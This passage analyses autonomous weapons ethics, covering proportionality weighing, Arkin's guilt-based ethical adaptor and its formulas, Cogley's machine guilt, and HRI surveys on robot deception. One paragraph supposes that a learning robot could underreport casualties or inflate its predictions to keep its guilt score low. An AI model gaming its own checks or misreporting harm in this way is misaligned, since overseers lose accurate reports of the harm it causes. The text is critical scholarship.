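An invented example shows how much depends on the size of that cost. A target has a value of 10. Weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying it and would kill three civilians on average. Weapon B has a 70% chance and would kill 0.5 civilians on average. Let *L* be the cost of one civilian death, in the same units as the value of the target. The expected scores are:

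A: 0.9 × 10 − 3*L* = 9 − 3*L*

B: 0.7 × 10 − 0.5*L* = 7 − 0.5*L*

Holding fire scores zero, A scores 9 − 3*L*, and B scores 7 − 0.5*L*. B scores higher than A when *L* exceeds 0.8, and holding fire scores higher than B when *L* exceeds 14.

| Cost of one death (*L*) | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | B |
| 10 | −21 | 2 | B |
| 20 | −51 | −3 | Hold fire |

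The target is worth twelve and a half civilian lives when *L* is 0.8, and less than one when *L* is 14. The same program with the same sensors can therefore permit many civilian deaths or almost none, depending on *L*. Raising the value of the target has the same effect as lowering *L*. If a commander rates the target at 20, both thresholds double, and the weapon keeps choosing A until *L* exceeds 1.6.

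Bad estimates can matter as much as the weights. If the software estimates that A will kill one civilian on average when the true figure is three, it will choose A whenever *L* is below 4. With *L* at 2, it would then choose the weapon that kills six times as many people as the alternative, even with no error in its arithmetic.

According to Zając (2023), the philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one, which comes close to giving a value for *L*. If the value of 10 stood for ten soldiers saved, *L* would be 1, and B would score higher than A, 6.5 to 6. Zając applies the ratio to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. The captain fired missiles at a building, killing a mother and child he knew were inside. Hurka's ratio would allow this if his men would otherwise have died, but it would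 not have allowed him to fire with two mothers and two children each inside.

Such cases are rare, because commanders can seldom say how many lives an attack will save. Destroying a tank might save nobody, or it might open the road for an offensive. One can enter the attack's value into the program as a number, but that number will usually be a guess about how the rest of the battle will go.

### A rule that contains a weighing

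The law does not provide *L* either. The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but does not specify the weights. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions on military doctrine for language models, includes a question about an attack that is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model could choose that answer every time and still be unable to determine whether to fire.

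Rules and consequences overlap here, because anyone who programs a weapon to obey the law has to program it to weigh consequences, as the proportionality rule requires. The legal weighing still differs from a utilitarian one. It leaves out harm to enemy soldiers, which a utilitarian would count in full. It also permits more harm, since a utilitarian rejects an attack as soon as the harm is greater than the benefit, while the law prohibits it only if the harm is excessive. According to Zając, the law also permits attacks in cases of doubt. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues for the opposite default, that soldiers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate, so a programmer has to choose between the two.

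A third difference is that the law permits proportionate attacks but does not require them. A program that always picks the highest score will fire whenever the score is above zero. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI objects to autonomous weapons because they could turn a legal permission to use force into an instruction to use it. Arkin's governor partly avoids this problem because it fires only when its orders require it.

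Zając thinks machines can comply with the rule in many situations if people divide up the work. He separates three tasks: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and judging whether the damage is excessive. The first is largely physics, and armies already use software for it. It gets harder when the harm is indirect, as when a strike on a bridge also damages a power plant and patients die because nobody can call an ambulance. Since power plants and hospitals hardly ever move, Zając suggests loading their locations into the weapon in advance. He leaves the other two tasks to people, who can do them in three ways:

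- They can send the weapon only where there are no civilians.
- They can judge a particular strike themselves before launch.
- They can attach a "price tag" to each type of military hardware, stating how much collateral damage is acceptable for destroying it.

A price tag is a fixed answer to the question about *L*, at least for one kind of target. It works best in a war of attrition, where one tank is worth about as much as another. Zając himself notes that a tank's value depends on whether it is blocking an important road, so a price set for the average tank will sometimes be badly wrong. Judgments made before launch can also go out of date. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a person and an AI system spent an hour assessing a non-explosive attack on an air-defence network that would also disrupt civilian fibre connections. The assessment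 began with a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the expected advantage became negative while the expected civilian harm stayed high. The simulation used assumed numbers, so it doesn't show how often that would happen in war, but it illustrates why a weapon carrying a price tag needs some way to detect that the price no longer applies.

### The argument from fewer deaths

The consequentialist argument for building autonomous weapons is that a military ought to pursue its legitimate aims in the way that kills the fewest civilians. If autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, it ought to use them. Arkin thinks robots may eventually meet that condition. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of dangers from AI, adds that if they do, restricting them also needs a moral defence.

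The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but in *Robots and Respect* (2016) he says that the case for letting machines pick targets in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

Other defenders also count the benefits to soldiers. Haiden and Richter (2025), in *Autonomous weapons*, point out that the weapons would protect soldiers' lives and their physical and mental health, and would relieve drone operators of work that can traumatize them for life. This matters especially because many soldiers are conscripts who never chose to fight. Riesen argues similarly on the Blog of the APA, but requires that the weapon follow the laws of war at least as well as a system with a person in control. Without a condition like his, the benefit to soldiers could outweigh additional civilian deaths. For example, a simple count of lives would favor a weapon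 that saved ten soldiers and killed four more civilians.

Riesen also hopes that robots could use non-lethal force where soldiers would find it too dangerous. He cites John Canning's idea of a machine that targets weapons instead of people, which might disarm a frightened civilian with a gun without killing him. This would also benefit enemy soldiers, whom most versions of the fewer-deaths argument leave out.

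Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without adding up lives, because under just war theory people have rights that a lower death toll cannot by itself override. If soldiers would have killed ten civilians near the front, and a weapon instead kills six in a village the soldiers would have avoided, those six villagers still have a complaint even though fewer civilians died.

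Some opponents object on principle and would reject autonomous weapons however few people they killed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public opinion in nine countries, measures this attitude separately from opposition based on consequences by asking whether people agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But many critics accept that consequences matter and dispute whether the military advantage outweighs the expected harm.

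### More wars and more weapons

The argument that autonomous weapons would reduce deaths compares two ways of fighting the same war, so it leaves out the harm from any additional wars the weapons cause. A weapon that halved the number of civilians killed in each war but tripled the number of wars would raise total civilian deaths by half.

Governments that send soldiers to war have to justify their deaths to the public. *Ethics that Fails to Regulate War, Ethics that Enhances War* argues that cheap drones and small crews already encourage states to attack more targets in more places, and that citizens pay less attention when few families have anyone at risk. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, including the drones that many critics of autonomous weapons accept, and that nobody has shown autonomy to be worse. This reply works against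 critics who accept drones, but a consequentialist still has to count the additional wars, whether or not earlier weapons also caused some.

In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Arandjelović predicts the reverse, that these machines could lead to fewer and less deadly wars. This disagreement is empirical, but tests of a weapon's accuracy cannot settle it. Anyone who defends the weapons by arguing that they would reduce total deaths needs evidence about how governments behave once they have them.

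Proliferation also matters, because anyone weighing a weapon's benefits has to consider everyone who will own it. Arkin imagined a robot with an ethical governor in an army that employs lawyers. A militia or a less scrupulous government could copy the airframe and targeting software but omit the governor, since its only effect would be to make the weapon fire less often. Fear of proliferation helped produce an international campaign for a ban, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes an open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for one. But a single country might not slow the spread by holding back, since its rivals might continue anyway. *Warfare* (2026) favours reasonable limits on use over a ban in advance, partly because some states refuse to join one.

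### Mistakes at scale

Autonomous weapons could have a lower error rate than soldiers and still make more wrongful attacks, if they attack more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that soldiers carry out 500 attacks in a month and hit the wrong people in 5% of them, which makes 25 wrongful attacks. If a fleet of autonomous weapons carries out 10,000 attacks in the same month and errs in only 1% of them, it makes 100 wrongful attacks, four times as many as the soldiers, even though its error rate is one-fifth of theirs.

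A software fault can also repeat across many weapons. If one soldier mistakes a tripod for a rocket launcher, the soldier next to him may notice, but if a drone makes that mistake because of a flaw in its training, every identical drone will probably make it too, perhaps at about the same time. A single update could later correct all of them, which is an advantage over retraining an army, but only after someone has noticed the deaths and found the cause.

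Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, says that speed and scale are already a danger in systems that only recommend targets. She cites a report on Lavender, software that marked people for Israeli air strikes. One source in the report said staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike, but the case shows that this approval may add little when a machine produces targets faster than people can examine them. People also contributed to Lavender's errors by choosing which patterns of behaviour, such as changing phones often, would count as suspicious.

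### Better than whom?

Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that machines would aim more accurately because they would be free of human biases and negative emotions. Testing this would require knowing how often soldiers hit the wrong people, and Bo says that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. States also haven't agreed on how many mistakes are too many, and the law gives no figure. She asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50%, or only at 70%. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, answers critics who say autonomous weapons violate distinction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. He thinks these critics misunderstand the principle, which forbids making civilians the object of attack and forbids indiscriminate attacks, but sets no maximum error rate for either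 prohibition.

A weapon's accuracy on one set of test images may not hold in a new town or a different season. Many states also admit that it is still difficult to train a system to recognize people who are surrendering, wounded or no longer fighting. A test that only counted the tanks a weapon found would miss failures to recognize these people, which are the mistakes that matter most here.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects the direct comparison between soldier and machine. Even a rifle has no single reliability score, since it jams more often in sand and a trained marine will keep it cleaner than a novice. Anti-radiation missiles home in on strong radio signals, and most cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The same missile may therefore be safe against an isolated radar but lethal to bystanders near a city. The better comparison is between a unit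 that has autonomous weapons and a similar unit that does not, on the same kind of mission. The result would then reflect the commander's choices as well as the weapon. Haiden and Richter's claim that criticisms of the weapons apply equally to human soldiers is most plausible when applied to those choices. It is less convincing about scale, since no soldier can make the same mistake in a thousand places at once.

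Arkin is now working on a way to score the weapons. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds the project, which he describes with Wagner and others. A simulator runs a weapon through many versions of a mission, such as the attack on the convoy beside the hospital. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. An added letter A would show that the weapon can also follow double intention. Commanders could use the scores to compare weapons. But the scale measures a weapon against the legal minimum rather than the record of human soldiers, so a weapon could score well above 1 and still kill more civilians than the troops it replaced.

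## Simulated guilt: an emotion built into a weapon

Arkin's governor relies on an estimate of harm that the software makes before the weapon fires. In 2009 Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam described a companion component, the ethical adaptor, for cases when that estimate is wrong. It keeps a running number called guilt, which rises after unexpected harm. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and colleagues later published the formula with a worked simulation, so anyone can check how guilt restricts the robot.

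### Why guilt

Arkin's team chose guilt from Haidt's list of nine moral emotions because it concerns a particular act. Shame makes a person think he is bad, whereas guilt makes him think he did something bad, which leads more easily to a change in behaviour. The team also cited psychological research in which guilt led people to make constructive changes.

The team left out compassion, which might seem a more natural choice for a weapon than guilt, because they found few psychological models of it that they could program. They admitted that some people would consider its absence a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse later, but to robots that look after children and old people.

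Some models of guilt didn't fit either. In one, people who realize they have acted on a prejudice become less willing to deal with the person they wronged until they get a chance to make amends. A drone rarely gets that chance with people it has bombed. The team chose a model published in 2003 by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, partly because it already contained a threshold, and they wanted one to determine when to switch weapons off.

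### What sets it off

After every attack, the robot works out how much damage it actually did, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It looks at noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and structural damage to civilian property. It then compares each with the estimate it made before firing. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the actual damage of type *i*, *d̂*<sub>i</sub> the estimate and *t*<sub>i</sub> a tolerance, guilt increases whenever

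*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̂*<sub>i</sub> > *t*<sub>i</sub>

With a tolerance of zero for noncombatant casualties, one unexpected death is enough. Operators and other friendly personnel can also raise the number by criticizing the robot's actions.

Under this test, deaths that the software predicted do not trigger guilt. Suppose it predicts that an attack will kill ten civilians, classifies that as proportionate, and the attack kills ten. Because the result matches the prediction, its guilt level does not change unless a person objects. A soldier who fired knowing that ten civilians would die might feel guilty for the rest of his life, even if lawyers told him the attack was legal. Arkin's team wrote that guilt should result only from *unintentional* effects, but the robot's test detects *unexpected* ones, and the doctrine of double effect depends on the difference.

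### From a probability to a quantity

Smits and De Boeck wanted to predict whether a given person would feel guilty in a given situation. Their model is

logit(*P*<sub>ij</sub>) = *a*<sub>j</sub>(*β*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub>)

where *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that person *i* feels guilty in situation *j*, and logit(*P*) means ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. If the situation's power to cause guilt, *β*, exactly equals the person's threshold, *θ*, the right-hand side is zero and the probability is one half. If *β* exceeds *θ* by 2 and *a* is 1, the probability rises to about 88%. The power of the situation is itself a weighted sum of components:

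*β*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *σ*<sub>k</sub>*β*<sub>jk</sub> + *τ*

In the adaptor, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes an amount of guilt instead of the logit of a probability:

*Guilt*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>j</sub>(*β*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub>)

The symbols stay the same, but several of them now mean something quite different.

| Symbol | In the psychological model | In the ethical adaptor |
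|---|---|---|
| *i* | A person | A robot |
| *j* | A situation | A situation that triggers guilt |
| *β*<sub>j</sub> | The situation's power to cause guilt | The weighted total of the harm, plus any operator input |
| *β*<sub>jk</sub> | The strength of component *k* | The amount of harm of kind *k* |
| *σ*<sub>k</sub> | The weight of component *k* | The weight of that kind of harm, from zero to infinity |
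| *θ*<sub>i</sub> | The person's guilt threshold | A threshold fixed for the robot at the start of the mission |
| *τ* | An additive scaling factor | An amount that comes from operator input |
| *a*<sub>j</sub> | A weight for the situation | A factor from 0 to 1 that falls as the mission's military necessity rises |

The psychologists considered a person's own appraisals, such as whether he was responsible, whether he had broken a norm and whether he kept worrying about it. The adaptor uses casualties and damaged buildings instead. The change to *a* matters even more, because it makes the adaptor's guilt smaller when the mission is important. Arkin's team made this part of the design, though nothing in the psychological equation requires it.

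### How guilt disarms the robot

The adaptor adds each new amount of guilt to the total, which can't go down during the mission unless an operator overrides it. The designers sort the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give more destructive classes lower guilt thresholds. When the total passes a class's threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. At the maximum guilt level, it disables all the weapons.

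The robot can still do reconnaissance or surveillance at that point, so it does not have to return to base. It gets its weapons back only after people have reviewed what happened, or if an operator overrides the adaptor, explicitly takes responsibility and accepts an outside review of that decision.

In the published simulation, an unmanned rotorcraft armed with precision-guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones. The maximum guilt level is 100. Military necessity is at the middle level, so *a* is 0.75. In the first kill zone, the robot bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then report that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot detects that the bomb also badly damaged a nearby civilian building.

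| Component | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total is 77, so

*Guilt* = 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second kill zone the robot has to use a missile, which causes more unexpected noncombatant casualties. The total reaches 100 and the robot loses all its weapons.

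Arkin's team said the weights were arbitrary placeholders for illustration, not recommendations for real missions. They built the prototype only to show that the mechanism could work. They also said that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable and that the robot does not experience guilt as a person might. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use his ethical architecture.

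### Two deaths and 1.5 points

The two deaths directly add only 1.5 points (0.75 × 2), while the misjudged damage adds the other 56.25 (0.75 × 75). This looks grotesque as a moral judgment, because the damaged building counts for more than ten times as much as the two deaths do directly.

Simulated guilt makes more sense as engineering. The governor's proportionality check depends entirely on the damage estimate. If a robot predicts no casualties and kills two people, its estimator may be faulty, and the same fault would affect every later attack. A large penalty for being wrong takes the most dangerous weapon away from a machine whose predictions can no longer be trusted. The adaptor works like a circuit breaker here, and the robot would behave the same if its number were called "error" instead of "guilt".

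The importance of the mission also changes the score for the same event. Each row of this table assumes the robot repeats the same mistake until it has no weapons left.

| Military necessity | *a* | Guilt from one attack | Attacks before total disarmament | Civilians killed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 | 4 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 | 6 |

Military necessity enters the calculation twice. The last two components count only harm beyond what the importance of the *target* allows, and *a* then discounts the total according to the importance of the *mission*. Proportionality gives a reason to accept more harm for a more valuable target, but it is less clear why a robot that has just misjudged the harm it would cause should be trusted for longer because the mission matters more. If anything, a robot that estimates harm unreliably is more dangerous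 on a mission with looser limits on damage.

The published sum omits the threshold *θ*, which amounts to setting it to zero. If *θ* were 20, the same attack would score 0.75 × (77 − 20) = 42.75. The sum also does not quite follow the written definition of the third component, the *number* of noncombatant casualties beyond those allowed. In the simulation this amount is 1, although two people died, because the programmers counted the error as one step of severity, from none to low. If both deaths exceeded the allowance and each counted separately, the score would be 95.25. If the target were important enough to allow both deaths and the damage to the building, the score would be 1.5.

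So the robot either carries on almost unaffected or comes within five points of losing every weapon, depending on how someone reads one definition. This is a minor fault in a prototype with made-up numbers, but it means that the moral decisions are in the definitions and the weights, and the guilt value only adds up the results.

The weight on friendly casualties is infinite, so killing one friendly soldier disarms the robot at once. Nothing in the formula prevents an engineer from setting the other three weights to zero, which would produce a robot that registers guilt only for its own side's dead. Arkin's team took their standard from the laws of war, the rules of engagement and an estimate of acceptable damage, and used guilt to enforce it. Before choosing the weights, someone has to answer LaGrandeur's question about what the robot's ethics should rest on, so guilt in this design can't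 be the source of the answer.

### LaGrandeur's objections

LaGrandeur objected that software of this kind can act only after an atrocity. The simulation supports his objection, although its incident was an accident. Two people died before the adaptor acted, and it took more casualties to disarm the robot completely. The adaptor is a backup to the governor, which is supposed to prevent wrongful attacks. But the adaptor depends on the same perception that may have caused the mistake. If the robot's sensors miss bodies under the rubble and nobody else reports them, its simulated guilt does not rise.

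People can also anticipate guilt. A soldier may hold his fire because he knows he couldn't live with himself afterwards, and this is probably the most useful effect guilt could have in war. The adaptor doesn't make the robot avoid attacks that might raise its guilt, so a robot with 99 points of guilt decides whether to use its remaining weapons exactly as it would with none.

LaGrandeur also doubted that a robot would learn much from its mistakes. Few battlefield situations are identical, and he asked how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before its database covered enough situations. The adaptor avoids part of this problem because it doesn't try to recognize similar situations. Once it disables the bombs, the robot can't use them against any target.

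The drawback is that simulated guilt may take away a weapon without correcting the error that led to the deaths. Suppose the robot killed the two civilians because its map left out a row of houses. Taking away its bombs limits the damage it can do, but the map is still wrong when it fires a missile. In the simulation, the missile also caused casualties that the robot hadn't expected. Arkin's team planned a review after each mission that would turn such incidents into new prohibitions, which would be learning in LaGrandeur's sense. They had not yet implemented the review, and the value of each new prohibition would depend on how broadly someone defined it.

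Each robot also has its own guilt total, so each of a hundred drones with the same faulty map could make the mistake before its adaptor disarmed it, unless a commander grounded the fleet first.

LaGrandeur's third complaint was that Arkin's 2007 report for the Defense Department, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, reduced guilt to a variable that is either true or false, whereas human guilt comes in degrees. In the adaptor as Arkin and colleagues later described it, guilt can be 38.5 or 57.75 and grows over a mission, so the complaint now applies only to the robot's *response*, which still changes in jumps. If the threshold for bombs were 50, a robot at 49 points would use its bombs as freely as a robot at zero, and at 51 it could not use them at all. Engineers could smooth this out fairly easily, for example by having the governor require more certainty about a target as guilt rises.

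He was also worried that extreme guilt can be self-destructive in people. At the adaptor's maximum the robot simply becomes a scout.

### Guilt as error correction

The philosopher Zac Cogley defends a more ambitious version in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. He argues that a robot working among people can't rely on fixed rules, because human behaviour is too inventive. Even a supermarket's self-checkout machines need a person nearby to deal with unusual cases. The robot will have to learn, and people learn a lot about how to behave from criticism and blame. Guilt helps them learn by prompting them to revise their view of a situation in which they chose badly. Cogley argues that a robot, which is certain to make mistakes, needs something with the same function, which he calls *machine guilt*.

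Cogley gives simulated guilt three parts. The robot must be able to represent that it acted wrongly, it must represent how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it evaluates its available actions. None of this requires pain. Cogley notes that even in people the sensory side of pain can be separated from its unpleasantness, so he expects that engineers could build a machine that registers a wrong without suffering over it. He leaves open whether the result should be called guilt.

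Cogley mentions Arkin's software as a rudimentary example of what he has in mind, but it lacks the most important part, the ability to change what the robot classifies as a wrongful attack. The adaptor records that something went wrong and how badly, and then removes a weapon. After the simulated bombing, the robot would estimate damage and apply its prohibitions just as it did before.

Machine learning comes closer. Cogley describes Noah Goodall's proposal for self-driving cars, in which people would score how morally correct possible actions are in recorded and simulated crashes, and a neural network would learn from the scores. Cogley suggests doing the same with battlefield recordings. Developers now routinely train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which does much of what Cogley asks for. The ratings mark an answer as bad and can indicate how bad, and the training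 makes similar answers less likely. Few people would call a chatbot guilty because it was trained this way, which suggests that the functional idea of guilt keeps little of the ordinary one.

Error correction also needs a standard for what counts as an error. In Cogley's design, criticism from the relevant personnel sets that standard. He discusses Robert Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley adds that the soldiers have all laid down their arms and are waving white flags, and that the robot has information that friendly troops recently suffered heavy losses to a fake surrender. If its commanders condemn the attack, machine guilt makes the robot less likely to do it again. But if they tell it they are relieved to have no prisoners to guard, the mechanism has nothing to correct. Officers could also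 use the mechanism to make a robot hesitate less, by scolding it every time it held fire.

A learning robot might also find ways to reduce its guilt without reducing harm. If its guilt depends on its own damage reports, and training rewards it for keeping guilt low, it could learn to underreport casualties. It could also learn to predict more casualties in advance, so that fewer of them were unexpected. If the limit on collateral damage were strict, these higher predictions would make the governor refuse more attacks, which might be desirable. With a loose limit, they could lower the robot's guilt without preventing any attacks. Engineers could prevent some of this by having someone other than the robot count the casualties.

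Cogley goes further, arguing that robots with machine guilt would deserve blame for their wrongs and that people would have reason to do something like punish them. But he also asks why engineers shouldn't just build a robot that revises itself as soon as people tell it that it acted wrongly. He thinks this would achieve the same correction, and that the choice between the two designs depends on how closely people want to copy human punishment.

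Simulating guilt in a weapon carries some risk. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues that Cogley describes, people played a game in which they had to find seven items. A robot called Robovie, which the experimenters controlled from out of sight, insisted that they had found only five and refused to admit that they had won. Afterwards, 65% of the participants held the robot accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. A weapon that expresses guilt after a massacre could similarly draw blame away from the people who programmed and deployed it. The Gradient presents the result as evidence that people could find it satisfying to punish robots. It could equally be a reason not to use the word "guilt" in a weapon's status report.

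### Letting emotion choose the theory

Arkin later gave emotion a larger role. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on human-robot interaction (HRI), funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which robots consult several moral theories. The settings were care and play, with no weapons involved. One robot would teach an older adult to sort pills. Another would play a board game with a child and decide whether to lose on purpose.

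The robot draws on utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, and the ethics of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In Kant's ethics, some duties, such as not lying, are absolute. Ross held that people have several duties, such as preventing harm and doing good, and that a more important duty can override a lesser one in a particular case. When these frameworks conflict, moral emotions help determine which one prevails.

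Suppose an old man keeps putting his pills in the wrong compartments and is close to giving up. A Kantian would tell him the truth. A utilitarian might praise him falsely if that kept him practising, but would also have to consider what happens if he takes the wrong pills. On Ross's view, honesty and the man's welfare both count, and the answer depends on which matters more in this case. The robot computes a level of empathy, which could tip the decision towards encouragement. The equation is the one for guilt with a new label:

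*Empathy*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>j</sub>(*β*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *a* depends on how much the situation calls for an empathic response. The same formula is used for both emotions, which is another sign that the moral content has to come from the inputs people give it.

The plan was to present the situations to 100 to 200 members of the public and to ethics experts. The experts would derive a recommendation from each framework, such as Kant's, and the public would say what they would do. The robot would store the answers as cases. When it met a new situation, it would look for a similar case rather than apply the frameworks itself.

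An abstract from the same project, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019), says the aim was to grapple with, and "perhaps sidestep", the lack of agreement about which moral theory is correct. It also warns against choosing a theory because it is easy to program. The same applies to weapons, since adding up expected deaths is much easier to program than respect for persons.

Emotion has a larger role here than in the adaptor because it helps determine the robot's choice instead of only enforcing it. Two robots with the same theories and the same facts could act differently because their emotional readings differ. But Arkin and colleagues planned to judge success by whether the robot's choices matched those of ordinary people or a consensus of experts. If the robot's empathy kept leading it to choose a framework that both groups rejected, the engineers would presumably adjust the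 empathy. The final standard is therefore human opinion, and emotion is a means of predicting it. Even if those opinions rest on feeling, as a sentimentalist could argue, the feelings that justified the robot's choice would be those of the people surveyed. And if the public and the experts disagreed, the robot's empathy level wouldn't show which of them was right.

### What the surveys found

The project's published surveys were mostly about when deception is acceptable. *From HHI to HRI* (Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the questions varied the person's age, the level of risk and whether the person was calm or frustrated. The researchers wanted to know whether a user's emotional state would change people's view of the right thing to do. They also considered whether it is worse to let a child cheat than to lose to the child deliberately. They wrote that it was largely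 an open question whether lessons from interactions between people carry over to robots.

Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues tested some of this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, using three online surveys of Americans in early 2023. They sent each survey to 100 people and kept 86, 82 and 78 responses. The possible deceiver was a person in the first survey and a robot in the second. The third added videos of the robot with the learner for most of the scenarios. The risky scenarios were sorting pills and teaching a child to swim by promising to catch her and then not catching her, and the low-risk one was the game Connect 4.

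Both the level of risk and the age of the person deceived affected whether respondents accepted the deception. The researchers cautioned that the risky and safe scenarios also differed in other ways, and that even the word "game" in the safe ones might have influenced the answers. They also noted that it is unclear how far people apply ethical theories when they make decisions. If people mostly don't, a robot that switches between Kantian ethics and utilitarianism may be a roundabout way to imitate them.

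These surveys show designers what matters to people, but risk and age are facts about a situation that a programmer could write directly into a rule. The surveys did not test whether a robot chooses better when an emotion selects its framework. In the team's earlier surveys, the public was cautious about deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills badly, and experts reached similarly cautious answers when they applied most of the formal frameworks. When frameworks agree like this, a robot does not need an emotion to choose between them.

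The approach would be harder to justify in a weapon. In the case of the soldier carrying his wounded comrade, a strict rule and a utilitarian calculation can give opposite answers. If a simulated emotion decided between them, the two men could live or die according to a number that reflects what happened to the drone an hour earlier. A drone that had recently caused unexpected deaths might spare the same two men that an identical drone, having just left its hangar, might not. A commander would also find it very difficult to predict what the weapon would do.

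It also isn't obvious whose emotions should count. A care robot rightly responds to the frustration of the person it is helping, since its purpose is that person's welfare. In an attack, the person most affected is the target. If a weapon responded to its commander's emotional state instead, his anger would again influence the decision, whereas Arkin had hoped that machines would behave better than people do under the strain of battle.

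### A robot with values of its own

Emotion would come closer to being a basis for a robot's ethics if the robot's standards grew out of it. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) proposed robots of this kind in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*. They rejected external rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because a robot could follow them only if it fully understood them and perceived every situation accurately. They suggested starting with what is good or bad for the robot itself, which depends on its body and simulated hormones. The robot would then learn about right and wrong from the people and robots around it.

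In their basic scene, a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot registers the harm, works out who caused it, and enters a state such as anger or compassion, which leads it to reproach or obstruct the attacker. Through many such encounters, it learns to predict how others will react and considers this when choosing its own actions.

Hope is a robot's expectation of something good, and fear is its expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief follows when the bad thing doesn't happen. The overall emotional value is hope plus relief, minus fear and frustration. Shame is like fear, but the robot expects social punishment such as contempt or ridicule. Pride is the expectation of praise. Because these emotions concern future events, they could restrain a robot before it did any harm, which the ethical adaptor cannot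 do.

Balkenius and colleagues outline a research programme for social robots and mention military uses only in passing. Their starting point would remove the advantage that Arkin saw in a weapon with no need to protect itself. A robot whose values begin with what is good or bad for its own body would have that need, and if frightened, it might shoot first as a frightened soldier does.

The robot would also learn its morals from the people who trained it. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different histories to develop different moral values, and they regard this as useful for experiments. An army would have to decide which soldiers should train its robots. The attitudes in the Iraq survey that Arkin cited suggest that this choice would matter a lot. A robot that learned shame in a unit that did not respect noncombatants would have little reason to expect contempt for mistreating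 a civilian.

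## Whether emotions make human moral judgment better or worse

Arkin took the idea of guilt from human psychology, and Balkenius and colleagues wanted robots to learn right and wrong from those around them. Copying human emotion makes sense only if emotion helps people judge and act well. Philosophers disagreed about whether it does long before robots existed, and psychologists have since tested parts of the argument on people who feel some emotions weakly or not at all. The evidence from war is harder to interpret, since soldiers have spared enemies out of pity but also beaten civilians out of anger.

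### Hume, Kant and the machine ethicists

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that moral judgments cannot come from reason alone, because they move people to act or to hold back. In his view, reason finds out what is true, but a truth moves only someone who already wants or fears something. A soldier may know that the man in his sights is wounded and that the law protects him. On Hume's account, this knowledge will stop the soldier from firing only if he also cares about the man, the law or the consequences of breaking it.

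Hume thought some feelings were poor guides to moral judgment. People sympathize more with a neighbour than with a stranger, and he thought they correct for this by taking a general point of view, much as they allow for distance when judging an object's size. A soldier who has just lost a friend will find that correction hard to make. Later sentimentalists disagree about how much a person must feel to make a moral judgment. Jesse Prinz holds that to judge an act wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions such as guilt or anger about it. Allan Gibbard holds that it is to accept norms under which guilt and anger would make sense, which someone can do without feeling either.

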